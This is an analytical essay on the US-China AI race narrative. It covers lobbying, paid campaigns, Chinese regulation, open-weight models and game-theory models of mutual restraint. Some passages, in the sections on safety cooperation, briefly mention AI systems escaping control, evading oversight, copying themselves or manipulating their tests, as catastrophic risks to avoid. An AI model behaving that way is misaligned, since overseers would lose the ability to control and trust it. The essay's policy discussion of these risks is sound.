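Companies have used the story most consistently to oppose rules for their own products. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but the veto is poor evidence that the China argument worked, because his main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

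In 2025 the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran Facebook and television adverts about the race with China. Its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". OpenAI went further in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The company's submission mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal. OpenAI wanted faster data-centre construction, more use of AI in government and looser copyright rules for training data. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke quote its warning that otherwise "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI".

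Some of these requests have more to do with China than others. New data centres would help American developers stay ahead. Free access to books and news articles might help too, if Chinese companies train on them without permission. But OpenAI would want that access even if China had no AI industry, so its claim that national security requires it is weak evidence on its own.

Some Americans have also cited China as an example of too much regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, uses the term "AI nationalism" for the belief that American AI companies serve the country's values and interests. It quotes one speaker who warned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". The campaign against SB 1047, by contrast, made sense only if Chinese companies would face lighter rules than Californian ones.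 The two arguments are compatible only if China is strict about what chatbots say and lenient about dangerous capabilities.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that each month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. His main example is a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but which never became law. Abiri finds that officials and companies in China use the same reasoning about the United States, so on his account it isn't only American.

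Abiri supposes that the race is real and asks whether deregulation would help to win it. He thinks it would help only if three things were true.

One assumption is that a lead lasts. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. This is a good argument against expecting one burst of speed to settle the contest. It is weaker against people who expect a long contest, because the United States could lose a small lead after even a short delay.

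Another claim is that rules slow companies down a lot. Against this, Abiri relies heavily on environmental law, where one review of the research found generally small effects on competitiveness. He also credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. But car makers had decades to adjust, and nobody yet has comparable evidence on safety rules for frontier AI.

Finally, the case for racing requires that going faster make the country safer overall, and his argument is strongest on this point. If AI capabilities spread within months, the dangerous ones do too. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon threatens the United States even if an American company built it first. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing models before release would reduce that threat, but the case for racing implies that governments should do without such measures.

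### Paid campaigns about Chinese AI

By 2026, some of the money promoting the idea of an AI race with China was going to social media. In *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* (2026), Taylor Lorenz reported for WIRED on Build American AI, a group that doesn't have to name its donors. In a video of April 1, the lifestyle influencer Melissa Strahle stood in front of an American flag and told 1.4 million followers that the country needed to invest in "American-made AI". She labelled the video as an advertisement but didn't say who had paid for it. The campaign also encouraged influencers to talk about the risks of Chinese AI to American jobs, privacy and security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

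Build American AI has ties to Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched the fund in August 2025 to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

A second investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026), identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles friendly to the AI industry. Some of the articles defended selling chips to China, and others attacked "AI doomers". One post was openly an advertisement and named Build American AI. This suggests that campaigns warning about Chinese AI overlap with those defending chip sales to China, but it doesn't show that the same donors paid for both.

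Some investors have also attributed opposition to AI at home to Chinese influence. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* follows the claim, popular among wealthy people in Silicon Valley, that China pays local activists to oppose data centres. The report found a lack of evidence for this, though it didn't rule out all Chinese influence on the debate. The claim could do harm, because people who object to a data centre's noise or water use would have to prove they aren't foreign agents.

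Beijing has also used the scandal. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, retold Lorenz's findings a month later as proof that America "hypes" the threat from Chinese AI. Its account of the paid campaign broadly matches hers, but a party newspaper has an interest in readers concluding that all warnings about China are paid for.

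### Two academic readings

Political scientists use "securitisation" to mean turning an issue into a security threat so that people accept measures they would otherwise debate. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the academic and policy literature and finds that this is happening to AI. In the "cold war" version, AI becomes the key to national security in a struggle between a dominant power and a rising one that is also an ideological contest.

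The critics whom He and Heeks review think the cold war story exaggerates China's abilities, helps technology firms and defence contractors, and makes joint research and regulation harder. He and Heeks leave open how China's AI will compare with America's. They are at least as interested in the story's emotional power, which may explain why it persists after its factual errors are corrected.

Kerry McInerney argues that talk of an AI arms race revives the "yellow peril", the old racial image of Asia as a menace to the West, and the idea of a clash between civilisations. Earlier critics of such talk had mostly worried about war and AI safety. Such prejudice could explain why some Americans readily believe the worst account of China's intentions, but it isn't evidence that any particular account is false.

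### Whether the story could make itself true

The worry is that belief in a race could cause one. American officials who believe in it restrict chips, relax rules and announce that they mean to dominate. Chinese officials who had thought of AI mainly as an economic tool then wonder whether the Americans know something they don't, and fund AGI as a precaution. American officials take the new spending as proof that they were right. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race in this way even if it isn't racing now. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors to a Cambridge essay collection in June 2026 thought the story's ability to fulfil itself mattered more than its accuracy.

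There is some anecdotal evidence for the early steps. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. In the United States, conservatives criticised Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026 for discussing international cooperation on a panel with two Chinese scientists. These anecdotes show that the race story makes cooperation harder, but they are far from enough to establish that it has changed Beijing's plans.

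Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries about what happens if only one side believes in superintelligence. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if the two superpowers had held very different ideas of what the bomb could do. This concern is in tension with the fear of a loop. Closing the difference in beliefs would mean persuading Beijing that superintelligence is possible and extremely powerful, which is also the best reason to try to build it first. Anyone who warns Chinese officials about losing control of AI therefore runs some of the same risk as the people promoting the race.

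### Replies to the critics

If OpenAI or Palantir gains from a claim about China, that is a reason to check the claim against evidence about China, but the claim may still be true. Rendall and colleagues give the most careful version of the suspicion, comparing the technology industry to past groups that had inside information and a narrow interest in confrontation, and that exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison fits well, since governments depend on AI companies for much of what they know about AI. It is a reason to discount what the companies say, but it doesn't show by how much.

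Not everyone who believes in the race profits from it. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with Biden's senior officials came back to keeping China from winning. The officials probably believed this story, since they repeated it in private. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose detailed scenario predicts an AGI race between the two countries without endorsing one. Two organisations that shaped Biden's policy, the RAND Corporation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation had no defence contracts to win, although it once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

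The critics have funders and employers too. The magazine Transformer discloses in the same article that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation has therefore funded both some of the thinking behind the race policy and a leading attack on it. Abiri teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law. Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI company. Neither these ties nor Palantir's contracts make the arguments on either side wrong.

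The United States and China are also rivals in AI, even if they aren't racing to superintelligence. Graylin thinks Washington has misread the contest but still calls the competition real and the risks genuine. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke expect rivalry to continue. Americans didn't invent the competition or its military side, since China's 2017 plan treated AI as a matter of international competition and military research. An American official could reasonably want to keep the best chips away from the Chinese army without believing in superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that staying ahead in an important but "normal" technology will seem to justify some of the same actions.

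Ordinary rivalry with China would not justify every measure defended by appeal to a race. It is a reason to buy better drones, protect secrets and compete for customers, and governments have usually done these things while regulating the industries involved. The argument that America can't spare even a few months for safety testing assumes that the race has a finish line close enough for those months to decide the outcome, and that the Chinese government is racing towards it.

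## The view that China is a model to learn from

Since 2021 China has issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI, while its companies have closed most of the gap with American ones. Some Western writers cite this as evidence that a country can regulate AI without falling behind. Others admire how fast China builds power stations, how freely its companies publish their models, or how hard it works to use AI in ordinary industries. Almost none of them want China's political system, so the main question is whether another country could get the benefits of each practice without that system.

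### Rules and progress

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, looked for lessons for other regulators. He had a more pointed reason to do so in May 2026, when Donald Trump cancelled an order on testing powerful models hours before he was due to sign it, because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The version Trump signed on June 2 calls for companies to submit models voluntarily 30 days before release, down from 90 in the earlier draft.

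Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, replied that China had largely caught up over four years in which it operated under the world's most burdensome AI rules. His main example is the 2023 regulation on generative AI, which requires developers to put thousands of sensitive questions to a model before release and get "correct" answers to at least 90 percent. Some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on chatbots and turned to industrial uses. The American lead shrank during this period, although it had looked likely to grow.

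Sheehan doesn't claim that the rules helped. He thinks policy matters far less than researchers, money and computing power. That leaves the modest claim that heavy rules and fast progress can exist together, which one country is enough to establish. But nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have moved without the rules, so the example doesn't show how much the rules slowed them, if at all. The tests also apply to models that the public will use, so the Chinese experience is poor evidence about rules that would limit training itself.

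Part of Sheehan's explanation is China's approach to regulation, which officials call "small, fast, flexible". Regulators wrote a series of narrow rules instead of one large AI law, reused tools from earlier rules, and left many details to technical standards that companies helped write. In 2022 they had only a crude understanding of algorithms, but years of meetings with companies taught them a good deal, and he thinks this has made enforcement more reasonable.

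Emmie Hine, a researcher in technology law, gives a less flattering account in CEPA's *China Walks Perilous AI Tightrope*. She thinks the rules are mostly reactions to scandals. The rules on recommendation algorithms followed an exposé about food-delivery workers who took risks in traffic to meet the tight targets set by their apps. The deepfake rules followed a face-swapping video that went viral in 2019. Officials also quietly relaxed the licensing of chatbots. In her view, the rules mainly give the Party a "hammer" for later use. The Party had used a 2008 competition law this way, first enforcing it during its crackdown on technology companies in 2020 and 2021.

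Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, also thinks China is fairly relaxed towards its AI companies. According to a University of Cologne blog's summary of her work, this may give them a short-term advantage over European and American competitors, but it risks China's leaders noticing a serious harm too late to reverse it.

If Hine and Zhang are right, Sheehan's example is less persuasive, because light enforcement would explain why the rules did so little damage. But Sheehan agrees that enforcement has become less burdensome. He attributes this to experienced regulators and Hine to the government's wish for growth. Both probably played a part.

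Narrow rules, technical standards and regular model testing by officials don't depend on censorship. The US Commerce Department already has a centre that tests models with OpenAI and Anthropic. Discretion in enforcement is much harder to separate from China's political system. Chinese officials can enforce lightly because every company knows what may happen if it offends the Party. An American regulator that enforced lightly would have no such threat, and if it suddenly enforced a forgotten law, a company could challenge this in court. Hine makes a similar point about the European Union, which has to enforce its AI Act evenly and can't use measures outside the law.

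Driverless taxis are Zhang's example of an industry that needs the state to act first, because they can't operate until someone changes the traffic and liability laws. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, she reports that robotaxis had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities, while American authorities had allowed commercial services in six. She attributes this to a hierarchy that can coordinate lawmakers, agencies and cities once it decides that an industry is strategic. She also accepts that slower, decentralised systems can protect liberty and public safety better, so the hierarchy that helps China move quickly here can also weaken those protections.

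### Power stations and state money

Dan Wang's 2025 book *Breakneck* argues for learning from how China builds. Wang calls China an "engineering state" that attacks its problems forcefully, and America a "lawyerly society" that uses the law to block almost everything, good and bad.

For AI, the comparison matters most in electricity. According to Wang's annual essay, *2025 letter*, China had a third of America's generating capacity in 2000 and more than two and a half times as much in 2024, while America's barely grew. Chan told Congress that China added over 540 gigawatts in 2025, about 80 percent of it solar and wind. He wants the United States to issue permits faster, spend more on processing requests to connect to the grid, and address transformer shortages.

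Nothing on that list requires one-party rule. Wang told NPR's Vincent Ni (2025) that France, Spain and Japan build plenty of public transport at reasonable cost "without trampling over their people". Railways differ from data centres, but the example is good evidence that having rights doesn't alone explain American delays. Wang also wants China to become more lawyerly. *Empire of Engineers* (2025), an extract from his book, comes with a warning about the harm to people when a state engineers its society as well as its infrastructure.

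A country that copied China's approach would find the waste harder to avoid. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, describes local governments racing to build data centres to meet targets, often with little thought for the grid or demand. Many state bodies also run their own machines, and China's rate of cloud use is about 28 percent, against roughly 60 percent in the United States. As a result, scattered small sites compete for the same scarce chips. The 2026 five-year plan is meant to bring decisions about where to build data centres back under central control.

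Competition between local governments probably explains much of the speed as well as the waste. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes a mostly local contest for subsidies that reduces profits. In electric cars, which many people consider a triumph of Chinese industrial policy, total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. Buyers, who got cheap cars, did better than whoever paid for the subsidies.

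Zhang offers a more ambitious defence of state ownership. In June 2026, when China's national AI fund was reportedly close to investing in DeepSeek, she argued in The Wire China that Americans misunderstood the purpose. She uses the term "platform state capitalism" for a government that manages its industries much as a large technology company manages an app store. The government attracts firms with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another and makes it hard for them to leave. On her account, the fund wasn't picking a national champion. DeepSeek had adapted its V4 models to Huawei's chips, so demand for Chinese hardware grows as more developers use those models.

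Critics point to the corruption and waste in China's earlier chip industry funds, and Zhang thinks they have missed a change of strategy. Her account is plausible, and the strategy resembles what Alibaba, Nvidia and Microsoft do when they invest in AI labs that use their products. But she describes what Beijing wants and gives no evidence that the new fund wastes less than the old ones did. The strict controls on leaving would also be very difficult to copy in a country where founders can sell their company to foreigners or move abroad.

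### How the United States came to want shares in AI companies

American officials often cite rivalry with China as a reason to adopt Chinese practices. Government ownership of companies is a good example because the argument for it changed as officials extended it from minerals to AI.

In October 2025 China announced sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that a country facing a "non-market economy like China" has to "exercise industrial policy", as Lawder reported for Reuters. According to a transcript on the IELP Blog, a trade-law site, Bessent said that China does about 95 percent of the world's processing and refining, and that for 20 years it had cut prices to drive out any company that set up a refinery in a market economy. He said Washington would therefore set minimum prices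 and promise to buy in advance. It had also begun taking shares in companies, including the chipmaker Intel and the rare-earths miner MP Materials.

This argument is reasonable for minerals. CFR's *The Shareholder State* makes much the same argument, on the grounds that private investors won't build a mine that a foreign government can bankrupt at will, but it leaves open which form of public funding is best.

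By June 2026 the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, estimated that the US government held stakes in about 20 companies. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* put the money committed at $10 billion, most of it for Intel. Public stakes in AI developers were also being proposed. Sam Altman of OpenAI had been privately suggesting one to officials for some time, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). On June 2 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies for a public fund. Three days later Trump said that making the public a partner in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would be "a beautiful thing". He said Americans would then like AI better, and Axios quoted him adding that the country was leading China and wanted to keep it that way.

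By then, the original reason had largely gone. Chinese models were far cheaper than American ones, but Anthropic's annualized revenue was nearly $47 billion, so it had little need for help against Chinese price competition. Trump's officials were mainly discussing who should get the gains. According to *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026), Bessent wanted to use the shares to fund Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. In July, Altman was suggesting that each leading company give the government a 5 percent stake, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). If Zhang is right that China's fund buys shares to influence what companies build, Washington would be using the same method for a different purpose.

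David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, objected that beating China would be no victory if America ended up with "a CCP-style social credit system", though a 5 percent shareholding is far from that. American law also sets limits that China's doesn't. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills, and Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes that Trump has so far taken shares only with the companies' consent. That consent is less meaningful, though, when a company also needs government contracts and export licences.

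Zhang argues that a government that owns part of an AI company may hesitate to act against it over safety or competition, because doing so would lose the government money. Amodei has proposed giving government the power to block dangerous models, but a government that owned shares would have to hurt its own investment to use that power. China has the same conflict of interest, but the Party has many other ways to discipline a company.

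### Giving models away

Open-weight release is probably the easiest Chinese practice to copy, because an American company did it first. According to Chan, Meta's Llama models were the industry standard for open models until Alibaba's Qwen overtook them. In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the venture capital firm Sequoia cites figures showing that Qwen was the basis of 69 percent of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1 percent two years earlier. Airbnb uses Qwen heavily for customer service.

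The American researcher Nathan Lambert has campaigned for more investment in open models because the United States is losing relevance in them to China. He first called his campaign the "American DeepSeek Project", which presents the Chinese company DeepSeek as both a rival and an example to follow. He later renamed it the ATOM Project in Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*.

The response sped up in the second half of 2026. In July, Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released an open-weight model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents the release as part of an American scramble to fight back. Nvidia's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared the same month, and a later version on Microsoft's website lists Amazon, AMD and Andreessen Horowitz among the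 signatories. In early October, several Western companies released open models within a week, as Capelouto (2026) noted in *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear*.

One of them was Beam, from the New York company Reflection. Emily Forlini of Fortune reported in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (2026) that in the company's own tests, Beam scored about as well as a model Z.ai had released in July and replaced in August. On December 1, Amazon released Ergo, which came much closer than Beam to the best Chinese open model and beat that model on Amazon's private tests (Amazon, 2026).

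Chinese companies had a reason to publish their weights that most American ones lack. Charles Sun of Yale, in the DigiChina collection, describes DeepSeek's releases as a commercial bet. When computing power is scarce, it makes sense to give the model away and compete on efficiency, which happens to suit the government too. A company with plenty of chips and millions of paying subscribers would be giving away its main product. Chan therefore suggests that Washington consider financial incentives for open models, so copying China's openness could mean copying some of its industrial policy. That openness may not last. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in the same collection, points out that nothing in the five-year plan stops a company like Alibaba from keeping its models closed.

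The main objection, which applies in any country, is that a developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it. The industry letter admits this, and adds that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need capable models of their own. That is fairly convincing for computer security, where defenders can use a model to find and fix holes before an attacker exploits them. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, because protecting a population takes far longer than patching software.

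Some Chinese experts share the worry. Singer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* reports that specialists convened by a Chinese standards body are studying whether terrorists could misuse open models and whether such models could help novices make biological weapons. An American open model would also carry this risk, even though it would not be subject to the Party's political tests.

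### Putting AI to use

Eric Schmidt's commission warned Congress about China in 2021. He and Selina Xu now argue that American technology companies are distracted by AGI while China concentrates on near-term uses of AI. CSIS groups them with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan and Kevin Frazier of Lawfare, who want the American approach to mirror China's more closely. Wang thinks Silicon Valley could learn from "the central planners", because AI labs have given little serious thought to the legal changes that would let AI do the work of doctors and lawyers.

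FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) most clearly separates China's use of AI from its political system. It rejects copying China's political model but argues that the United States should match the scale on which China puts AI to work. This has an added attraction for people who fear a race to superintelligence, because a country can compete over useful applications without having to reach any particular level of AI first.

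A March 2026 article for the Lowy Institute in Australia attributes China's advantage to how its government describes AI. China's 2017 plan presents AI as a national mission, while documents such as the EU's AI Act present it as a threat, and the article argues that the resulting uncertainty slows adoption in the West. Its evidence is conversations with 25 Australian, Chinese and American professionals, including clinicians and teachers who knew that colleagues were using AI but not whether their institutions allowed it. These conversations are thin support for a claim about whole societies. The argument also fits poorly with Sheehan's account, in which China has both a national mission and heavy rules. A clear rule would have resolved the clinicians' uncertainty about whether they could use AI.

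It isn't certain that China is ahead in adoption at all. CSIS compares three surveys that point in different directions.

| Survey | What it counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

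All three are at least a year old, which is a long time in this field. China's lead is much clearer in factories, where it had about 2 million robots in 2024, compared with fewer than 400,000 in the United States. But China is also the world's largest manufacturer, and another government can't acquire that industrial base by adopting the same policy.

Singer thinks the Chinese plan could fail, for example if local governments waste money competing with one another, as they did with data centres. He worries more that it could work too well, with AI spreading so fast that it eliminates the jobs graduates trained for and causes unrest that even an adaptive authoritarian state would struggle to manage. Chinese officials have thought of this, and the AI Plus policy calls for assessments of the effect on employment.

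He advises Western governments to treat China as an experiment and watch how it copes with problems they will probably face later. This is easier than imitating China and needs no change of political system. But it requires reliable figures, and local officials with targets to meet have a reason to inflate theirs.

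## The view that China is a necessary partner on safety

Derek Thompson, an American journalist, spent two weeks in September 2026 questioning a dozen specialists on China and AI. He had grown tired of hearing clever people defend America's AI strategy with claims about a country they admitted they didn't understand. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, sets out the argument he often hears in four steps:

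1. The United States has to slow AI down before it builds something people can't control.
2. It can't do that unless China slows down too.
3. China won't.
4. So the United States can't either.

This is an odd place to stop for anyone who believes the first step, that AI will escape control unless America slows down. If that step is true, the argument ends in catastrophe, so the obvious response is to look for a way to make the second or third step false.

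People who see AI as a contest for markets reject the first step, since they don't expect AI to escape anyone's control. Aschenbrenner rejects the second, because he thinks a country two years ahead could stop for six months and keep its lead. Sheehan's work on Chinese regulation also casts doubt on the second step, because Chinese companies caught up under heavy rules. Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that China is racing to superintelligence at all, in which case it would have much less to give up.

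People who see China as a partner mostly dispute the third step. They think China's choice depends partly on what the United States does and on what each government can find out about the other. Some also want to shift the discussion from speed to safety. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, write that neither country is ready to slow down but the two still have plenty to discuss. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) makes a similar case to Americans, arguing that they have a security interest in AI safety even if they neither trust China nor slow their own work.

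### Why each country gains from the other's safety

The worst AI disasters would spread beyond the country where they began. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, point out that someone in Dalian, Dallas or Delhi could use AI to engineer a pathogen or attack hospital networks. A system that escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou would threaten Americans about as much as one that escaped in San Francisco. Even Americans who regard China purely as a rival therefore have a selfish reason to want its laboratories to be good at safety.

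The argument for partnership applies only to some dangers. A chatbot that embarrasses the Communist Party is no problem for Washington, and the two governments are unlikely to agree soon about surveillance or military AI. Wagman (2026), who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that they need to agree only about catastrophic risks. Neither government would benefit from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight or speed up the development of their own successors.

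On this view, safety research is the easiest thing for the two countries to share. Rendall and colleagues think joint research might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail, by making it more likely that whoever deploys a superintelligence first knows how to align it. That should appeal to anyone unsure which country will get there first. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests a rough test for what to share. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it.

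In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing gives a reason to talk that doesn't depend on superintelligence or on any further AI progress. Xiao worries that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. AI systems act quickly, so officials would have little time to find out what had happened, and in a tense period they might assume it was an attack. Xiao proposes joint or parallel exercises based on such failures, and a way for the two governments to contact each other about incidents whose cause is unclear.

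Xiao has also made the case in the state-run China Daily. *Beyond the AI race* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that no country can manage alone. But much of the article praises China's diplomacy, and it contrasts China's wish to share AI with a rival vision based on export controls and alliances. That is close to the official line, so the article is better evidence of what Beijing allows to be said in public than of how worried its officials are.

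Some former American officials support talks for a less friendly reason. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, calling dialogue a matter of "self-preservation". She said that talking to Chinese officials shows Americans what China is doing and where it is failing, and that without dialogue they would struggle to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument could persuade hawks in Washington, but it could just as easily discourage Chinese officials from taking part.

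Some people who want to keep China behind also want to work with it on safety. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire, who served in the Biden administration, favours tighter export controls and also supports cooperation on safety. Amodei took much the same position in September 2026, in an essay in which he asked Washington to keep its chip controls and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (quoted in ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026).

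### A worked example

A shared interest in avoiding disaster doesn't by itself stop a race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma shows. The outcome can change if the calculation includes the danger of the race as a separate factor.

The payoffs stay the same. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and the reduced payoff of 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and the other country gets 0. But now, if either or both race, there is a probability *p* of a disaster, in which case each country gets −10 instead. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the reasoning.

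A country that races alone gets 4 with probability 1 − *p* and −10 with probability *p*, so its expected payoff is 4 − 14*p*. If both countries race, the expected payoff for each is 1 − 11*p*. If only one holds back, its expected payoff is −10*p*.

| Risk of disaster (*p*) | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 3 | 3.3 | 0.45 | −0.5 |
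| 10% | 3 | 2.6 | −0.1 | −1 |
| 20% | 3 | 1.2 | −1.2 | −2 |

Racing alone becomes worse than joint restraint once *p* exceeds 1/14, or about 7 percent. Above that level, neither country gains by racing if the other holds back. But a race is also stable, because if one country is already racing, the danger exists anyway, and the other would only give up its share of the prize by holding back.

Game theorists call this a coordination game because it has two stable outcomes and the players have to reach the better one. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call it a "trust dilemma" and argue that superintelligence creates one. They say the assumptions that make superintelligence seem worth racing for also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous.

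In the same example, if the risk is 10 percent, holding back is the better choice for a country that thinks its rival is at least 69 percent likely to do the same. If the risk is 20 percent, a 31 percent likelihood is enough. The more dangerous both governments think a race would be, the less they have to trust each other.

The 7 percent threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone brought lasting dominance worth 20 instead of 4, the risk would have to exceed 57 percent before restraint was stable. If the disaster were human extinction and counted as −1,000, a risk of about 0.1 percent would be enough. Much of the disagreement between people who want to beat China and people who want to work with it is about how much winning would be worth and how bad the disaster would be. Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real, but he doubts that superintelligence would give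 anyone a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, the prize is smaller and restraint is easier to sustain.

### The RAND model

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find the same two situations without choosing particular payoffs. In their model, one country reaches AGI first and gets a payoff *A*, while the other gets *B*. Each has an even chance of being first if both work at the same pace. If only one accelerates by neglecting safety, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. Both countries lose *c* if either accelerates.

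A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both will race. If the loss is larger, they are in a coordination game. Suppose being first is worth 10 more than being second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent. The gain is 2, so joint restraint is stable only if the shared loss is more than 2.

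In this model, a race stays stable no matter how large *c* is, because one racer is enough to bring the whole cost. That may be too pessimistic, since two countries rushing separately have two chances to make a fatal mistake. If that doubles the risk in the worked example, holding back becomes the better response even to a racing rival once a single racer's risk passes 1/12, or about 8 percent. Above that point, neither country needs to trust the other to hold back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that an assumption of this kind would change the game.

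In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to race for good if the other cheats, but the threat works only if AGI is unlikely to arrive before it can be carried out. So if the gain from accelerating exceeds the shared cost, restraint is hardest to sustain when AGI is close. People who expect AGI within a few years have the most reason to want an agreement, but if they are right, there would be little time to punish a country that broke it.

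### Disagreement about the danger

Both calculations assume that the two governments agree on the size of the risk. If Beijing puts it at 20 percent and Washington at 3 percent, Washington expects about 3.6 from racing alone, so it races. Beijing expects this and races too, although it thinks the race will probably leave it worse off than restraint would. Rendall and colleagues argue more generally that even people who are trying to be responsible will disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone.

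It is unclear which government would be less cautious. Trump has warned that regulating AI would help China overtake America. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans interpret each new result as a step toward AGI, while China's leaders look at the evidence without assuming that AGI is approaching. China's leaders could end up less worried than American researchers but more worried than the White House.

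Supporters of talks reply that governments can learn from each other. Sheehan wants the two sides to compare how they test models for dangerous abilities, such as evading human control. He accepts that Americans can't simply believe a Chinese official who claims to take a risk seriously. But he thinks a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side has really thought about the problem. He calls this confidence in the other side's understanding rather than its intentions, and he doesn't think trust is necessary.

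Xiao calls trust essential, but hopes for a minimal level of it, built up through small technical projects. This is close to what a country needs in the worked example, which is a good guess about what its rival will do. That guess depends largely on knowing how dangerous the rival thinks a race would be. But the same conversations could also persuade Beijing that the prize is worth far more than the 4 in the example.

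Wagman suggests that the two governments could postpone the disagreement by agreeing now on warning signs, and slowing particular kinds of work only if those signs appear. Her list includes AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research without people, models getting better at manipulating their tests, and sudden jumps in the use of computing power. This is more promising than negotiating a limit on the pace of AI development, because a government that thinks the danger is remote can sign without expecting to give anything up. But most of these signs would appear first inside a company, and a company close to triggering a slowdown would have a strong incentive to interpret them in its own favor.

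### Hidden breaches

A government could also sign an agreement and secretly break it. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike missiles or aircraft, is hard to count. Aschenbrenner dismissed treaties partly because he thought a small secret lead could be decisive.

In the worked example, a government has no incentive to cheat secretly when the risk of disaster is above 7 percent, because it would face the same disaster as everyone else even if nobody found out. The harm comes from suspicion, since a government that thinks the other is probably cheating will start to race too. Below 7 percent, governments do have an incentive to cheat, so inspections have to deter cheating as well as reassure each side.

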